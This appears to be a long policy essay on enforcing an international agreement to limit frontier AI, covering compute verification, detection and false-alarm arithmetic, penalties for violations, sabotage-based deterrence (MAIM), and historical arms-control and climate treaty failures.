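These years begin when somebody pays for the work, not when the report is published. Almost two years after Scher and Thiergart's report, Friedman points out that Plan A's own assessment rates core work on inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. One way to shorten the wait is to avoid new chips altogether. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a MIRI working paper, takes this approach, describing a monitoring system that engineers could in principle build from off-the-shelf parts.

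### A ban without verification

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. It relies on its members' commitments and on information they volunteer (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024).

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, but the Convention gave nobody the right to inspect the plant. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989, when the Convention had been in force for fourteen years. It is still in force, and by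 length of time alone it is one of the more durable arms agreements.

The case should lower expectations of whistleblowers in a closed state. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet it had one decisive defection in fourteen years. Even if it employed only 20,000, that is one defection per 280,000 person-years of work. At that rate, a secret AI project with 500 staff would have a 0.2% chance of exposure each year instead of 92%. An agreement that guaranteed foreign interviewers and safe ways to report would presumably raise that chance, but nobody knows by how much.

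In another respect, the comparison is too pessimistic about AI. A weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine plant, but a frontier training run is harder to disguise, at least while it needs so much hardware.

### Combining the layers

Several mediocre detection methods can together catch most violations. If three methods each independently catch half of all violations, the probability that a violation escapes all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so together they catch 87.5%.

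The result depends heavily on the layers being independent. If instead each layer catches 90% of the half of violations that are easy to find and 10% of the half that are hard, each still catches half overall, but the three together catch only about 64%. A cheater who knew the difference would choose the hard kind and face a 27% chance of being caught. Network taps, power meters and chip features would all miss an undeclared data centre, so adding a fourth device at declared sites would do little to help find it, though a whistleblower programme might.

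MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* offers a more hopeful argument. In ordinary computer security, a single mistake puts the defender in trouble, but a government cheating on an agreement has to stay hidden, so it fails if it is caught even once. Inspectors can add sensors over time without revealing how sensitive the sensors are. A cheater who cannot estimate the risk of being caught may decide not to try.

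### The chips that Plan A cannot trace

Plan A depends on finding nearly all the chips that exist when the agreement begins. Astral Codex Ten reports that the two governments could trace 98.5% of them, an estimate it credits to the scenario's supplement on covert projects. Most of the chips are in data centres too large to hide easily, and investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

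However, the article first uses the figure to mean the share of all existing chips that the two governments could find, and later to mean the share of China's chips that the United States could be sure of auditing. The two meanings leave very different numbers of chips unaccounted for.

Analysts measure AI computing power in H100-equivalents, units with the processing performance of one H100. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projected that the world's total would grow from about 10 million units in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. At its growth rate of 2.25 times a year, the total would be about 36 million in October 2026, though the true number could be well above or below this projection. The untraced 1.5% of that would be about 540,000 units. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's total at about 1.7 million.

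If the 1.5% refers only to China's chips, the remainder is much smaller. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that China had about 2 million units at the end of 2025, and 1.5% of that is 30,000.

Either remainder would be far too large to allow under a halt. At 40% of theoretical speed, 540,000 H100s would reach the limit in the MIRI draft in about 77 minutes, and 30,000 would reach it within a day. Plan A can work with more hidden computing because the monitored projects keep advancing and should stay ahead. In its scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 of the world's roughly 200 million units, or 0.25%. So 98.5% may be good enough for an agreement that aims to keep cheaters behind rather than stop everybody.

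Reaching 98.5% may be difficult. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 units into China through 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's computing power and exceeds the global remainder of 540,000. Indictments and press investigations account for fewer than half of those chips. Many probably run in ordinary commercial data centres, where inspectors could count them if Beijing declared them. But because customer records would lead investigators to the wrong place, investigators would need Chinese cooperation or good intelligence to find them.

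### When inspection exposes too much

More inspection can make an agreement less attractive to the government being inspected. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but whatever it reveals may also help a rival attack or outcompete that state. If one side needs more inspection than the other can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even though both would prefer one to an arms race.

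"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that inspections thorough enough to prove Iraq had disarmed after the 1991 Gulf War could also have shown its enemies how weak it was and where to strike. The paper finds the same trade-off in the arms races between the world wars and in the Cold War.

With the payoffs from the previous section (*T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1), a government complies if the chance of timely discovery is at least 50%. Now suppose stricter inspections raise that chance from 50% to 60% but also expose secrets, which reduces the value of complying from 3 to 2.5. The required chance rises to 62.5%, so a government that would have complied under the weaker inspections now cheats.

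Inspectors might learn how a developer trains its models, or even help steal them. The leader has more secrets to protect, so it has more to lose from the same inspection. Friedman observes that Plan A still requires each side to trust the other not to use inspections for spying. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected a proposed way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because of similar concerns about proprietary information.

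Engineers are trying to weaken the trade-off by building systems that answer an agreed question and reveal nothing else. The MIRI working paper describes a system in which confidential data never leaves the monitored site, even in encrypted form. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes from the history of nuclear inspections that, with enough preparation, checking AI chips should be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed. That preparation includes finding secure and affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and starting an incomplete inspection system early so that governments can quickly close the gaps when they have the political will. Harack and colleagues likewise expect early research to reduce both the cost of verification and governments' fears about security.

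### When alarms are ambiguous

Inspectors will often find something suspicious that has an innocent explanation, such as a faulty power meter or chips missing from a delivery, so better verification does not always make an agreement more stable.

Suppose 5% of years contain a violation, and the system raises an alarm in 90% of those years and in 10% of years without one. Over 1,000 years, it would raise 45 alarms in the 50 years with a violation and 95 false alarms in the other 950. Only 45 of the 140 alarms, about 32%, would be real.

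A year without an alarm is much more informative. Only 5 of the 860 such years would contain a violation, so the absence of an alarm lowers the probability of cheating from 5% to 0.6%. The system is therefore very good for reassuring governments, but its alarms are rather weak grounds for an accusation.

If governments abandoned the agreement at every alarm, false alarms alone would give it a 9.5% chance of ending each year and even odds of lasting about seven years. Making the detection system more sensitive could shorten the agreement's life. If inspectors lowered the threshold for an alarm so that they caught 99% of violations but raised false alarms in 20% of years without violations, the share of alarms that are real would fall to 21%.

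Successful deterrence has a similar effect. If the original system deters enough cheating that violations occur in just 1% of years, only 8% of its alarms are real. Officials who have seen a dozen false alarms may dismiss a real one.

The remedy is to reduce false alarms as well as missed violations. Suppose governments act only when two independent layers, each as accurate as the original system, both raise an alarm. They would catch 81% of violations instead of 90%, but 81% of their alarms would be real instead of 32%, and false alarms would occur in fewer than 1% of years. This is probably a good tradeoff for an agreement that one mistaken accusation could destroy, but a worse one if a single missed violation could be decisive.

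Governments can also end up fighting about verification itself. Inspections under New START stopped during the pandemic, and Russia later refused to reschedule them. In January 2023, the United States made its first formal accusation that Russia had violated the treaty, citing those inspections and a missed meeting of the treaty's commission. Russia suspended its participation the next month, citing Western support for Ukraine, but both countries said they would keep to the limits on weapons. Under the Iran deal, inspectors reported that Iran was complying, and the United States left anyway. American critics objected partly to what the deal left out, such as ballistic missiles, and inspections could not have resolved that objection.

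Wasil and colleagues describe a more successful arrangement under START I, the earlier treaty between Washington and Moscow. A joint commission of diplomats, soldiers and technical experts met several times a year, and either side could call a special session. Its proceedings were confidential, so one government could ask about a suspicious finding and the other could explain it before anyone made a public accusation. The two countries settled their disputes under the treaty through the commission and other diplomatic channels.

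## Responding to violations

A government that discovers a violation must decide how to respond, and a government considering cheating will try to predict that response. The repeated game described earlier allowed only one response, a permanent return to racing. In practice, governments can choose from milder and harsher responses, and an agreement can specify in advance which response will follow each violation.

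### How large a penalty has to be

Let *G* be what a government gains by cheating, *p* the chance that the others discover it, and *F* the penalty they then impose. Cheating does not pay if

*pF* ≥ *G*

If a violation brings a gain of 3 and the other parties discover it 60% of the time, the penalty therefore has to be at least 5, or at least 10 if they discover it only 30% of the time.

This assumes that the cheater keeps what it gained. If the response also takes the gain away, for example by having inspectors delete the forbidden model and every copy of it, the cheater profits only when nobody finds out. The condition becomes *pF* ≥ (1 − *p*)*G*, and the necessary penalty falls by *G*, from 5 to 2.

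| Chance of discovery | Penalty needed if the cheater keeps a gain of 3 | Penalty needed if the response removes the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| 60% | 5 | 2 |
| 30% | 10 | 7 |
| 10% | 30 | 27 |

Taking away what a violator gained by cheating provides most of the deterrence when detection is good, but very little when detection is poor. It is also hard to do with AI, because a violator can hide a copy of the model weights and researchers remember what they learned.

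A party considering cheating will discount any penalty by the chance that the others never impose it. Suppose cheating would gain it 3 and has a 60% chance of being discovered. A penalty certain to follow discovery would have to exceed 5 to outweigh the gain, and one that the party considers only 50% likely would have to exceed 10. Threatening a more severe penalty may not help, because severe penalties usually do more harm to the government that imposes them and are therefore harder to believe. A penalty of 20 that the party considers only 10% likely produces an expected loss of 1.2. A penalty of 6 that it considers 90% likely produces an expected loss of 3.2, which outweighs the gain.

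*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that governments will be unable to switch off each other's chips, and concludes that a great power's main reason to comply would then be to protect its reputation. But a good reputation is worth most to a country that needs to trade with others. A government that expected advanced AI to make it self-sufficient would care less about its reputation and would also have the most to gain from cheating.

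### From a private question to the use of force

The table lists the main responses from mildest to most severe.

| Response | Who could use it against whom | Effect on the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Private consultation | Any party against any other | Preserves it, but gives a cheater time |
| Publication | Any party or the inspectors, against a government that cares about its reputation | Leaves the limits in force, but makes compromise harder |
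| Suspended benefits | The coalition against members that depend on its chips, models or expertise | Leaves the limits in force |
| Cuts in chip supply | The United States and its chip-making allies against countries that import chips | Leaves the limits in force, but pushes the target to make its own chips |
| Sanctions | Large economies against smaller ones | Strains it, especially if some parties refuse to join in |
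| Resumed development | The United States and China against each other | Suspends the limits or ends them |
| Sabotage or force | Strong states against weak ones, or nuclear powers against each other at the risk of war | Probably ends cooperation with the target |

The MIRI draft starts with consultation. A government that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Scher and colleagues took the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, and they think even five may be too long. Their concern is reasonable, because 30,000 H100s could reach the draft's training limit about five times over in that period.

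Baker and colleagues suggest that when the evidence is ambiguous, inspectors could escalate by requesting clarification, investigating one site, applying more intrusive checks there, demanding a pause in the use of the suspect chips, and finally imposing partial penalties. It might be better to demand the pause at the start, while the government prepares its explanation. This would prevent a guilty operator from finishing its training run during the consultation, though an innocent operator would lose a few days of computing.

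Inspectors also have to work out who is responsible. A customer may have misled a cloud company, or the company may have acted with its government's help. Baker and colleagues point out that cloud companies and host governments should notice violations on their own chips or territory before foreign inspectors do. An agreement could require them to report what they find. A government that stayed silent about a large violation would then have broken the agreement itself, even if no one could prove that it had ordered the violation.

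Suspending benefits works only against a country that has benefits to lose. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology, which they can lose if they cheat. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes equivalents for AI, such as revoking the licences that chips need to run, or chips that deactivate themselves after a set amount of computing. These would hurt a country that relied on imported chips much more than they would hurt the United States, which designs most of them.

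Formal sanctions have a similar limitation. Violations of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can go to the United Nations Security Council, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. Under the MIRI draft, either country could also block a surprise inspection on its own territory, because surprise inspections need the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the text from If Anyone Builds It, gives the council fifteen members and lets a majority order inspections. That removes the veto, but the United States and China may refuse to join a body that can outvote them.

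The two leading countries can always threaten each other with resumed development. This threat is the main penalty in the verification-only agreements that Aarne and Petrie describe, but acting on it would end the whole agreement, even over a small violation. A more proportionate penalty would let the injured country carry out one training run of the same size as the forbidden one. That would restore the balance between the countries and leave the cap in place, but the world would then contain two dangerous models instead of one.

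### Whether violators need punishment or help

Scholars of international law have long disagreed about how much penalties matter. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, in *On Compliance* (1993), argue that governments generally intend to keep the agreements they sign. They attribute most breaches to ambiguous text, a lack of money or administrative capacity, or the time that large changes take. Sanctions are expensive and governments seldom use them. Chayes and Chayes would therefore rely on openness, procedures for settling disputes, and technical and financial help.

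George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accept that compliance is high and enforcement rare, but think this is because most agreements require states to do little more than they would have done anyway. They measure an agreement's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. States usually gain more by cheating on a deeper agreement, so it needs a larger penalty.

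The penalty condition shows how both views can be right. If a government would gain only 0.1 by failing to report an incident, and the others would find out 60% of the time, a penalty of 0.17 is enough to deter it. Embarrassment might be a large enough penalty in that case, but it probably would not be if the gain were 3.

Many duties in an AI agreement would be of the kind Chayes and Chayes describe. The website version of the MIRI draft gives governments 120 days to find and register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would count, so a country with few inspectors could easily miss some in its universities. The draft also limits a single run that modifies an existing model to 10²³ FLOP, and developers could honestly disagree about where one run ends and the next begins. In these cases, help with the registry and a quick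 ruling on what counts as one run would do more good than sanctions.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom are more persuasive about the cap on large training runs, the ban on hidden data centres and the restrictions on research. A government could gain a great deal by breaking these rules on purpose, and building a secret data centre would be a deliberate violation rather than the result of unclear wording.

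Deliberate cheating can look like incompetence at first. If 5,000 chips are missing from a registry, either a clerk made a mistake or someone has diverted them. Offering help can partly distinguish the two, because a government that has merely lost track of its chips has little reason to refuse foreign auditors. But a cheater could accept the auditors and waste their time, so the offer needs a deadline.

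### The Montreal Protocol and the INF Treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It required its members to stop buying these chemicals from countries outside the agreement and, later, to stop selling them to those countries. As more countries joined, staying out became less attractive, and eventually every member of the United Nations joined.

The threat of the penalty was credible because imposing it cost members little and reduced competition for their own chemical companies. However, it is hard to say how much the penalty contributed to the success, because members rarely had to apply the restrictions to a major producer, substitutes for the chemicals were fairly cheap, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for them.

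Members of the Montreal Protocol, which phases out ozone-depleting chemicals, combined help with pressure when one of them fell short. In 1995 Russia and several of its neighbours warned that they would miss the deadline for ending production. Foreign donors paid to close Russian factories, while the other members restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals. Russia stopped making the main ones at the end of 2000, after the deadline, and the agreement survived.

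The INF Treaty, also signed in 1987, ended very differently. It banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and accused the United States of violations of its own.

The American government tried several of the milder responses. It raised the accusation privately, then made it public, and called meetings of the treaty's commission in 2016 and 2017. In December 2017 it restricted exports to two Russian companies and announced research on a missile of its own. By then, American officials said, Russia had deployed the weapon. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, and, as Scher and colleagues note, Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by it either.

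The United States was confident it had detected a violation but lacked a suitable penalty. Export restrictions on two companies were too small to change Russia's decision. Deploying the same kind of missile would have matched the violation but also broken the treaty, and few European governments wanted to host such weapons. Some American officials had a separate reason to leave the treaty, because China had never joined and had built many missiles of the banned type. A better penalty might therefore have only delayed the treaty's end.

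An AI agreement could face both situations. The United States and China could treat third countries much as the Montreal Protocol treated outsiders. The website version of the MIRI draft does this by presuming that members may buy AI chips and non-members may not. If either country caught the other cheating, the position would be much closer to the INF Treaty, with few options between protesting and resuming the race. The drafters would have to create intermediate responses, such as pausing suspect data centres or conducting a matching training run.

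### Protective actions in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft goes further and permits force. Article XII lets any party take "protective actions" if it has credible evidence that a state or group is trying to build superintelligence, whether or not the target has signed the agreement. These include launching cyberattacks on AI projects, seizing chips and destroying hardware by military means. Except in an emergency, the party must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.

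A government that acts must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the action as a pretext for taking territory or changing a regime. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews each action afterwards. If the council finds an action unnecessary or disproportionate, it can call for sanctions against the government responsible.

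Such a threat should not in itself discourage governments from signing, because the article applies equally to countries that stay outside or withdraw. But governments could still be reluctant, because a signatory gives up the right to treat a strike on its own data centres as aggression. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* warns that a government is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty.

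Scher and colleagues reply that states will protect themselves regardless of an agreement's text, and that most agreements leave this unstated. They prefer to state it because potential violators are easier to deter if they know what to expect, and because a written rule can limit abuse. They hope the short consultation deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling before attacking.

The reply is reasonable for small states, but less so for China or the United States. Scher and colleagues cite three precedents: the Stuxnet computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. None of the targets had nuclear weapons. A nuclear power that had promised not to retaliate would still face enormous pressure to do so after foreign missiles hit its territory. The threat might therefore be least believable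 against the countries most able to build superintelligence.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, proposes deterrence that could begin before any agreement exists. They argue that no great power would allow a rival to build superintelligence alone, because the rival could then dominate it or lose control of the system. Each would threaten to sabotage the other's project before it succeeded. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The attacks would escalate from covert interference with training runs to strikes on data centres and, in the extreme, wider hostilities.

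The penalty condition helps explain a criticism from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They argue that a country loses about as much by halting its project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well continue. On this view, sabotage removes the gain from cheating but adds little penalty. If the gain is 3 and sabotage has a 60% chance of success, deterrence still needs a penalty of 2, and the only penalty may be the money the country wasted on the project.

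Sabotage may not remove the whole gain from a violation either. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that sabotage would probably delay a project but not stop it. Developers can restore a copy of the model saved before the attack, and even Stuxnet seems to have damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he has taken part in, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both continued more slowly. A threat strong enough to deter might have to include attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which would be much more likely to start a war.

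Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the threat can be useful even against a government determined to continue. It could steer that government away from the riskiest methods and force it to divert money from research to protecting its data centres. If the government protected them and refused to negotiate, its rivals would learn something about its intentions.

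### Whether the threat would start a war

Nuclear deterrence works largely because each side could retaliate after an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as a minimum prize that would make a first strike worthwhile:

*V* = [*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/π

Here *I* is the upfront cost of the strike, *D* is the damage from retaliation and π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate. If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, the prize must be worth 102 to justify a strike when π is 50%, and 910 when π is 10%. Secure weapons therefore make a first strike very unattractive. The paper assumes that the loser of an AI race could not retaliate, and would also suffer if the winner lost control of its system. Waiting is then dangerous, and fear of ruin no longer discourages a government from acting first.

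Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not rely on retaliation, because the sabotage comes before the rival has won. That answers the comparison with nuclear weapons, but it makes the timing of an attack crucial. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence works partly because it has a clear red line, since everyone knows when a nuclear attack has happened. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest fully automated AI research as a red line for MAIM. Abecassis objects that automation increases gradually and that a government might notice too late. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the process to take months or years, and add that vague threats can deter too. No rival has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never said exactly what would provoke a military response.

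An agreement could ease this problem by setting a red line that is easier to check, such as a limit on training compute. Abecassis recommends moving the red line to an earlier stage, either the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Sabotage therefore seems more promising as a last resort for enforcing a clear limit than as a replacement for one.

Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, estimates that MAIM has about a 25% chance of working. He gets this by multiplying three estimates: a 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States builds superintelligence alone, a 60% chance that, if so, China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. The same numbers imply a 17% chance that China carries out the sabotage and the United States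 does not back down. That would not always mean war, but it is a large risk to accept for a 25% chance of success. Delaney's estimates are personal judgements, and *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that experts differ dramatically on how likely a preventive war over AI is.

Hendrycks and Khoja think critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They think governments would consider sabotage anyway, and agreed steps of escalation would make it less chaotic. They also think wary rivals would never accept a halt unless they could detect and stop violations, so deterrence might lead to an agreement instead of preventing one. This is a fair defence if the alternative is an unrestrained race. It is weaker once an agreement is working, because the threat of force then adds a new danger. Only about a third of the alarms in the earlier example were real, and an attack prompted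 by a false one could start the conflict the agreement was meant to prevent.

Relying on sabotage also conflicts with protecting AI models. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing models, but weak enough for rival governments to monitor and sabotage AI projects. That level of security would be hard to maintain, and even harder for a company to justify to its customers.

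### When the target makes its own chips

Cutting off a country's chip supply hurts it more than a protest would and is much less dangerous than an attack, but it works only while the country depends on imports. Suppose a country would suffer a loss of 10 if it lost all its AI chips, and the loss from a cutoff is proportional to the share it imports. If it makes 20% of its chips at signing, a cutoff would cause a loss of 8, which is above the required penalty of 5. Once it makes more than half of them, the loss would be below 5. If its share rises by ten percentage points a year, that happens just over three years after signing.

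Even a complete cutoff of chip supplies takes time to work, because the target keeps the chips it already has. If computing power grows 2.25 times a year, the rate used earlier, a country cut off for one year would still have about 44% of the computing power it would otherwise have had. That could be more than enough to finish the forbidden training run.

Better algorithms weaken the penalty further. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses "enforcement breaking point" for the compute threshold at which a policy stops being effective. As dangerous training needs less compute, more countries can do it with the chips they have. If that requirement keeps falling threefold a year, the rate cited earlier, a project that needs 20,000 chips when governments sign will need about 740 three years later. A domestic chip industry that seemed too small to matter could easily supply them.

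The United States has already used part of this leverage against China. It has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since 2022, so it cannot threaten to cut off those chips unless it first sells China more of them under the agreement. China would keep the additional chips if the agreement collapsed. China can also retaliate. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, which chipmakers and many other industries need, and the two governments suspended some of their newest restrictions soon afterwards.

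Scher and colleagues mention a penalty that depends less on continued supply. Each country could install switches that let the other permanently shut down its AI chips, or chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep running. Either system could stop a violator's monitored chips immediately. But a switch would be a tempting target in a crisis, and neither system would affect chips a country had secretly made without the controls.

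The MIRI draft's controls on chip factories and chip research would preserve the coalition's leverage from threatening to cut off chips, but they would require China to stay behind in chipmaking for as long as the agreement lasted. The Chinese government has spent more than a decade subsidising a domestic chip industry to catch up. If it refused to stop, the coalition would need another penalty ready before the threat became ineffective.

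## How agreements fail politically

Inspections and penalties protect an agreement from governments that cheat. An agreement can also fail while every party complies, for example because a new leader dislikes it or officials gradually stop using it. In the repeated game, a single number, *q*, stood for all these political failures, but they have different causes, and some give more warning than others.

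### Failure to ratify

A treaty can fail after the negotiators have finished. The US Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds vote, so 34 of its 100 members can block one that both governments want. A president whose party holds 50 seats needs at least 17 votes from the other party.

In June 1979 President Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, which would have limited each country to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers. The Senate's Foreign Relations Committee approved it by only nine votes to six. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on the treaty, and the Senate never held one.

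The United States and the Soviet Union never ratified SALT II, but both stayed close to its main limits until the United States deliberately exceeded one of them in 1986. Washington did accuse Moscow of some violations before then. An unratified AI agreement might not do so well, because foreign inspectors would need legal authority to enter privately owned data centres, whereas each side could check most of SALT II with its own satellites.

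Hawkish presidents find it easier to get arms agreements ratified. In *The Ratification Premium* (2018), Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz argue that a hawk's support for an agreement reassures sceptics, because a hawk would have rejected bad terms. Suppose half of all possible treaties are good and any president would sign 90% of the good ones. If a hawk would sign 10% of the bad ones and a dove 60%, a senator can be 90% confident that a treaty is good if a hawk signed it, but only 60% confident if a dove did.

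A dovish president has to offer more concessions than a hawkish one to win Senate votes for an arms control treaty. President Carter promised more military spending while the Senate considered SALT II, and President Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex while seeking votes for New START. A president known for toughness towards China might therefore get an AI treaty through the Senate with fewer concessions, but would also be less likely to negotiate one. The concessions could also do harm. If senators demanded a large military AI programme in return for their votes, China might reasonably doubt that the treaty limited much.

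The president can still bargain with undecided senators while they want clearer wording or money for a particular programme. If they stop making demands, they have probably decided to vote no, which is an early sign that the agreement is in trouble.

### A change of government

A president who joins an agreement without Senate approval makes it easy for the next president to leave. Obama brought the United States into the Paris climate agreement this way in 2016. Donald Trump had already promised during his campaign to cancel it, and he announced a withdrawal in June 2017. Under the agreement's exit terms, he had to wait until November 2019 to give formal notice and then another year for it to take effect. The United States left on 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost, and rejoined under President Biden after 107 days. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first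 day back in office in January 2025, and it took effect a year later.

The Paris agreement survived both US withdrawals because nearly every other country stayed in, but an AI agreement between only the United States and China would end if either withdrew.

The change from Biden to Trump also affected AI diplomacy. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) lists several American initiatives that lost priority afterwards, including work through the G7 and the United Nations. But Kraus finds that France had begun to turn against strict AI rules well before Trump's election, so the change of president explains only part of the shift.

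US presidential elections are frequent enough to pose a serious risk to a long AI agreement. The party in the White House changed in 11 of the 20 elections from 1948 to 2024. Suppose a new party in power would abandon the agreement 30% of the time. Each election would then carry about a 16.5% risk of ending the agreement, which would have a 28% chance of surviving seven elections. Seven elections span roughly the thirty years that a long halt might need. If support in both parties reduced the 30% to 15%, the chance of survival would rise to 55%.

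In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009), Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel studied how changes of leader affected whether states kept their military alliance commitments between 1919 and 1989. They distinguished new leaders who relied on different groups in society from those who kept their predecessor's supporters. A change in supporters made non-democratic states more likely to break their commitments, but had no clear effect in democracies.

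The finding is only modestly reassuring about the United States, because its main alliances rest on ratified treaties that both parties have supported for decades. Neither the Paris agreement nor the Iran deal had that protection. The finding is more worrying for China. Xi Jinping is 73, so a long halt would have to survive his succession, and the next leader might depend on different supporters.

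Candidates who intend to leave an agreement usually say so publicly, as Trump did more than a year before he announced the first US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement.

### A quarrel over something else

A government can also suspend an AI agreement to gain leverage in an unrelated dispute. The United States and Britain signed their Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025. It covered AI, nuclear energy and quantum technologies, and included plans for the two countries' AI institutes to improve their understanding of the most advanced models.

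The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* creates no legal obligations. Either government can end the arrangement with 180 days' notice, unless they agree on another date. But the memorandum's start depends on "substantive progress" on a separate trade deal, and this condition made the notice period irrelevant.

In December 2025, less than three months after the signing, officials confirmed that the United States had suspended the pact. Britain said Washington had been pressing for trade concessions outside technology, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses 'historic' technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). China Daily (2025) reported that the Americans disliked Britain's approach to digital regulation, food standards and industrial goods. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, cited the trade condition and said he hoped work would resume once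 Britain had made enough progress. None of these complaints concerned a breach of the AI provisions.

The two governments began talking again in February 2026, mainly about nuclear energy. The parts on AI and quantum computing were making no progress, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in RIA Novosti's *СМИ* (2026). By August the United States was threatening 100% tariffs over Britain's tax on large digital companies. Ventura (2026) reported in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* that Britain had signalled it might reconsider the tax. In late October the pact was still only partly revived, and companies had abandoned some of the linked investments, according to Kirkwood (2026) in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*.

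The dispute did not stop all cooperation on AI. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the two defence ministries were setting up a separate partnership on AI and autonomous systems. Cooperation may be safer when it is run by ministries that want it for their own reasons and have no part in the trade talks.

Linking agreements adds their risks together. Suppose an AI agreement has a 3% annual risk of collapsing on its own, and a linked trade deal has a 10% annual risk of a dispute that ends both. The AI agreement's annual chance of survival falls from 97% to about 87%, and its chance of lasting ten years falls from 74% to 26%. An American–Chinese agreement would face the same danger from trade disputes even if its text did not link AI to trade.

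Linking an AI agreement to trade can also hold it together, because a government that would lose trade benefits by leaving has more reason to stay. This works best if the parties cannot easily suspend the AI agreement over a trade complaint. If trade officials start to mention the AI agreement in their own negotiations, that is an early sign that the link is becoming dangerous.

### Capture by companies and local officials

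National governments sign agreements, but companies and local officials do much of the work of carrying them out. If they would gain from weaker rules, they may persuade the government to change its position, or quietly obstruct the rules while the government believes they are complying.

In 2022 France proposed extending the European Union's AI Act to general-purpose models. About eighteen months later, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. By then, a French AI company, Mistral, had raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, the former digital minister Cédric O, had warned that compliance costs could kill the company. Kraus thinks Mistral helps explain the reversal. The EU kept rules for general-purpose models, but Chatham House, a British research institute, reports that France and Germany weakened them. It also reports that the digital industry's spending on lobbying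 in Brussels rose by more than half in the four years to 2025, to $175 million.

A treaty could face different obstacles in China, where regulators answer to the state and the Communist Party and tend to enforce AI rules selectively, in campaigns that follow political priorities. *A Narrow Path*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, begins with a twenty-year moratorium on the most powerful AI. It relies on national regulators independent enough to shut down training runs and even dissolve companies. A Chinese regulator under pressure might overlook one incomplete report, then a more serious omission, and eventually end up protecting a forbidden project.

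China's central government rewards local officials for growth and investment, so they may protect a successful AI company from inspectors. During China's air pollution campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong provinces under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their factories.

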